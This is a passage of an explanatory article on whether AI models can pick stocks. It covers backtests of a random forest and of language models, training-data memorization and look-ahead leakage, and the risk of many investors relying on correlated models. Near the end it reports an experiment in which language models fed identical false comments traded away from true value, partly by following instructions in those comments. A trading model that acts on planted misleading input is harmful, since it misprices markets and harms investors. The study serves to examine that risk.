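An investor who copied a manager's trades perfectly would repeat every mistake and earn the manager's return, minus the investor's own costs. If a manager sells a stock that then doubles, the network is correct only if it predicted a sale. Predicting a hold would count as an error, even though an investor who followed that prediction would have made money.

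Software meant to beat managers has to learn from returns instead. *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, a 2025 working paper by Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, is the most favourable test of this so far. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes the model as a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The researchers retrained it every year on all data since 1980, using 170 public inputs such as company accounts, analysts' forecasts and interest rates.

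They then let this "AI analyst" adjust the portfolios of 3,337 US stock funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. It sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance and, where possible, swapped weak holdings for similar stocks with better prospects. If a holding looked particularly bad, it sold the stock and put the money in an index fund. It started over each quarter from the manager's actual holdings.

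Walsh (2025) reports in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* that the changes added $17.1 million per quarter to the average fund's returns. The managers had produced $2.8 million of alpha, and the AI did better than 93% of them. The researchers were so surprised that they spent a year looking for mistakes. For a $1 billion fund, $17.1 million a quarter would be almost 7% a year.

Walsh also writes that the AI increased returns sixfold, but the sixfold figure is relative to alpha, not total return. If a $1 billion fund earns $25 million in a quarter, an extra $17.1 million raises its return by about two thirds.

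The AI changed roughly half the holdings every quarter. If each swap cost 0.3% of the money involved, a $1 billion fund would pay about $1.5 million a quarter, which is small compared with the gain. But the model relied mostly on simple inputs such as company size and trading volume, which also indicate how hard a stock is to trade. If much of the gain came from small, rarely traded stocks, the real costs could be far higher. The researchers limited this problem by choosing replacements similar to the stocks already in the fund and measuring returns against stocks with similar characteristics.

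The experiment also gave one fund at a time a tool that its competitors did not have. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. The paper's website, *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, presents the gains as an estimate of what it costs managers to turn public data into profitable picks. As those costs fall, more investors will act on the data and share prices will adjust.

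The performance of real hedge funds fits Noh's warning. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu of 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. Before 2017, funds that used AI to generate trading signals beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that had adopted AI early.

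AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 35 basis points a month, so the advantage probably came from the strategy rather than the firm. But the AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, and most bet on broad economic trends, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could replace the manager of a US stock fund. A fund counted as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned the technology, so some of the other funds may have used AI too.

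### Models that remember the test period

Testing a language model on past data poses a problem that the random forest avoids, because the model's training text may cover the period being tested. A forest trained on data up to 1999 contains no information about 2000, but a language model trained on text up to 2025 has been trained on articles about the winners and losers of 2022. Suppose a researcher runs a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done in the past, and gives the model only the information available in January 2022. The model can still favour a company because later articles described the company's success. The backtest then shows a profit that the model could not have earned at the time.

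In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured this memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

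A model's memory of its training data can also produce trading profits. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), models traded before 598 company earnings announcements. An agent based on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it was given the company's name and the announcement came before its training cutoff. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points.

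News can also give a test information from the future, even if the model has memorized nothing. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. If the researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the program can use those results to buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad news. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade with this error and lost 6.7 when it had to wait for the next opening price.

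Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing a model only on dates after its training data end, but this leaves a short test period. They can also hide the names and dates to keep the model from matching the test data to its training data.

### Ten language models in the Chinese market

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, took the second approach. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the AI company StepFun and other institutions, had ten language models trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The test covered 548 trading days, from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each model started with 1 million yuan, could not sell short, and paid trading costs.

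The models received code names such as "asset_0006" instead of company names, and numbered days instead of dates. Their only other data were prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these. To check whether this hid the stocks' identities and the dates, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 combinations of stock and date. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days for the date, the best model got both right only 1.5% of the time.

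Hiding the stocks' names changed how StepFun's model explained its trades. When given the names, it called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", although its data didn't include what the company makes. With the names hidden, it wrote only about price trends, volatility and losses. When it received only the list of stocks and its own account, it traded if the names were real and otherwise kept all its money in cash.

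The index returned 36.9% over the period, and five of the ten models beat it. Zhu and colleagues then divided each model's return into three parts:

return = common return of all stocks + return from style + selection alpha

Style here means a tendency to hold certain kinds of stock, such as recent winners or volatile companies. Selection alpha is what remains, so it is the closest measure of stock-picking skill. The table gives figures for five of the models, in percent over the whole period.

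| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

(The three parts do not add up to the total return, at least partly because the parts are averages over several runs and the total is a median.)

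Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models with a positive selection alpha, and its 0.2% over more than two years is practically zero. Qwen earned by far the highest return, but its stock picks did no better than expected for its investment style. The four models with the worst alphas also traded the most.

Models that need much less computing power did about as well. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional machine-learning models on earlier Chinese market data, and the best returned 86.6%. An LSTM, the type of network Cohen and colleagues used, returned 43.9% when set up to choose stocks rather than imitate managers. The published comparison does not give selection alphas for these models, so their returns may also have come from style.

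*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026), published in October 2026, seven months after the Reuters column, used this test to argue that AI was still some way from making stock pickers more productive. Klement explains the memory problem well and rightly looks past the high returns to the alphas. But Klement says the test lasted 16 months, when it lasted about 27, and describes it as a test of how well models use public information. The models had no news, company accounts or analysts' reports, so the result can't show how well they would judge an ambiguous company like Klement's company B, and it doesn't support a claim as broad as the title.

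### Newer tests with news

Wang's November 2026 test did include news. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies during the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. They received each headline only after it was published and traded at the next day's opening price. Wang ran the test 91 times, showing company names and dates in some runs and hiding both in the others.

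None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%. In 2026, with names hidden, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. A simple rule that followed price trends returned 19.0%.

Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry sector. Decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the models' decisions ranked at the 54th. Two of the models traded again without headlines, or with headlines about the wrong companies, and their results were not measurably worse.

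The models' timing was also poor. On average, their portfolios were 69% in stocks when the market peaked in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

In this test, a single run's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so a model could have had an alpha of 10% without reaching statistical significance. The average over all runs is more informative, but it combines models of very different quality, none of them larger than mid-size. A stronger model, or one with private research to work from, might do better. The models were good at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. A fund company could use such a model to carry out a manager's rules even if the model can't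 replace the manager's judgment.

### What happens if many investors use the same model

Even a good AI stock picker might become less useful if everyone had it. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment by Steven Edwards that shows how similar AI stock picks could be. Edwards had GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies, from value investing to betting against the crowd. Each simulated investor chose 50 US stocks, and the 50 most popular made up a portfolio.

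Edwards tested the portfolio over 561 trading days starting in January 2024, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The portfolio, which gave larger companies more weight, returned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Its alpha was about 10% a year after adjusting for six factors, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

This is the best result for a language model among these tests, but Edwards doubts that it shows skill. When Edwards asked GPT-4o for 50 stocks without assigning it a personality, 46 were the same as those chosen with the personalities. The 100 investors' personalities therefore made little difference to the picks, which favoured the companies that appear most often in the media. Many were large technology companies, which did very well during the AI boom. A test in a market where those companies fall would show whether any of the alpha remains.

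Andrew Lo of MIT and four co-authors studied what such similarity could do to a market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each model's trading into a part that responds to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out across many traders. If they are correlated, some of the variation never disappears:

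variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between models. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and estimated a σ² of 0.021 and a floor, ρ × σ², of 0.010. With 100 models, the variance would fall by 99%, to 0.0002, if the models were independent, but it falls by only about half with this correlation.

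Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies might therefore spread risk less than investors expect. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the published t-statistic of 3.94 suggests.

The researchers then simulated a market for one stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they were reacting to correct information.

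With neutral comments, every order from the language models pushed the price towards the stock's true value. When every model instead received the same eight false comments, claiming that the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet. With only language models trading on these false comments, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Part of the effect may come from the models following instructions, because the comments also told them to trade on the lower estimate.

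Many investors have made the same trades at the same time before. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites August 2007, when quantitative funds with similar holdings all reduced their positions together. But the evidence on whether AI leads to this is mixed. In the study of hedge funds that NBER summarises, the returns of AI-driven funds had an average pairwise correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other funds using the same type of strategy. These funds probably built their own models, whereas investors who all ask the same chatbot might behave more alike.

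*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that language models in Federal Reserve experiments followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also covers a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the input included them. Nobody has yet tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

Heavy use of a popular model could also make fund managers more predictable. If a manager let such a model choose the trades, a competitor could give the same model similar data and guess what the fund would do next. The guess would not be exact, since in Wang's test two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But the competitor would no longer have to train a network on five years of the fund's holdings first.
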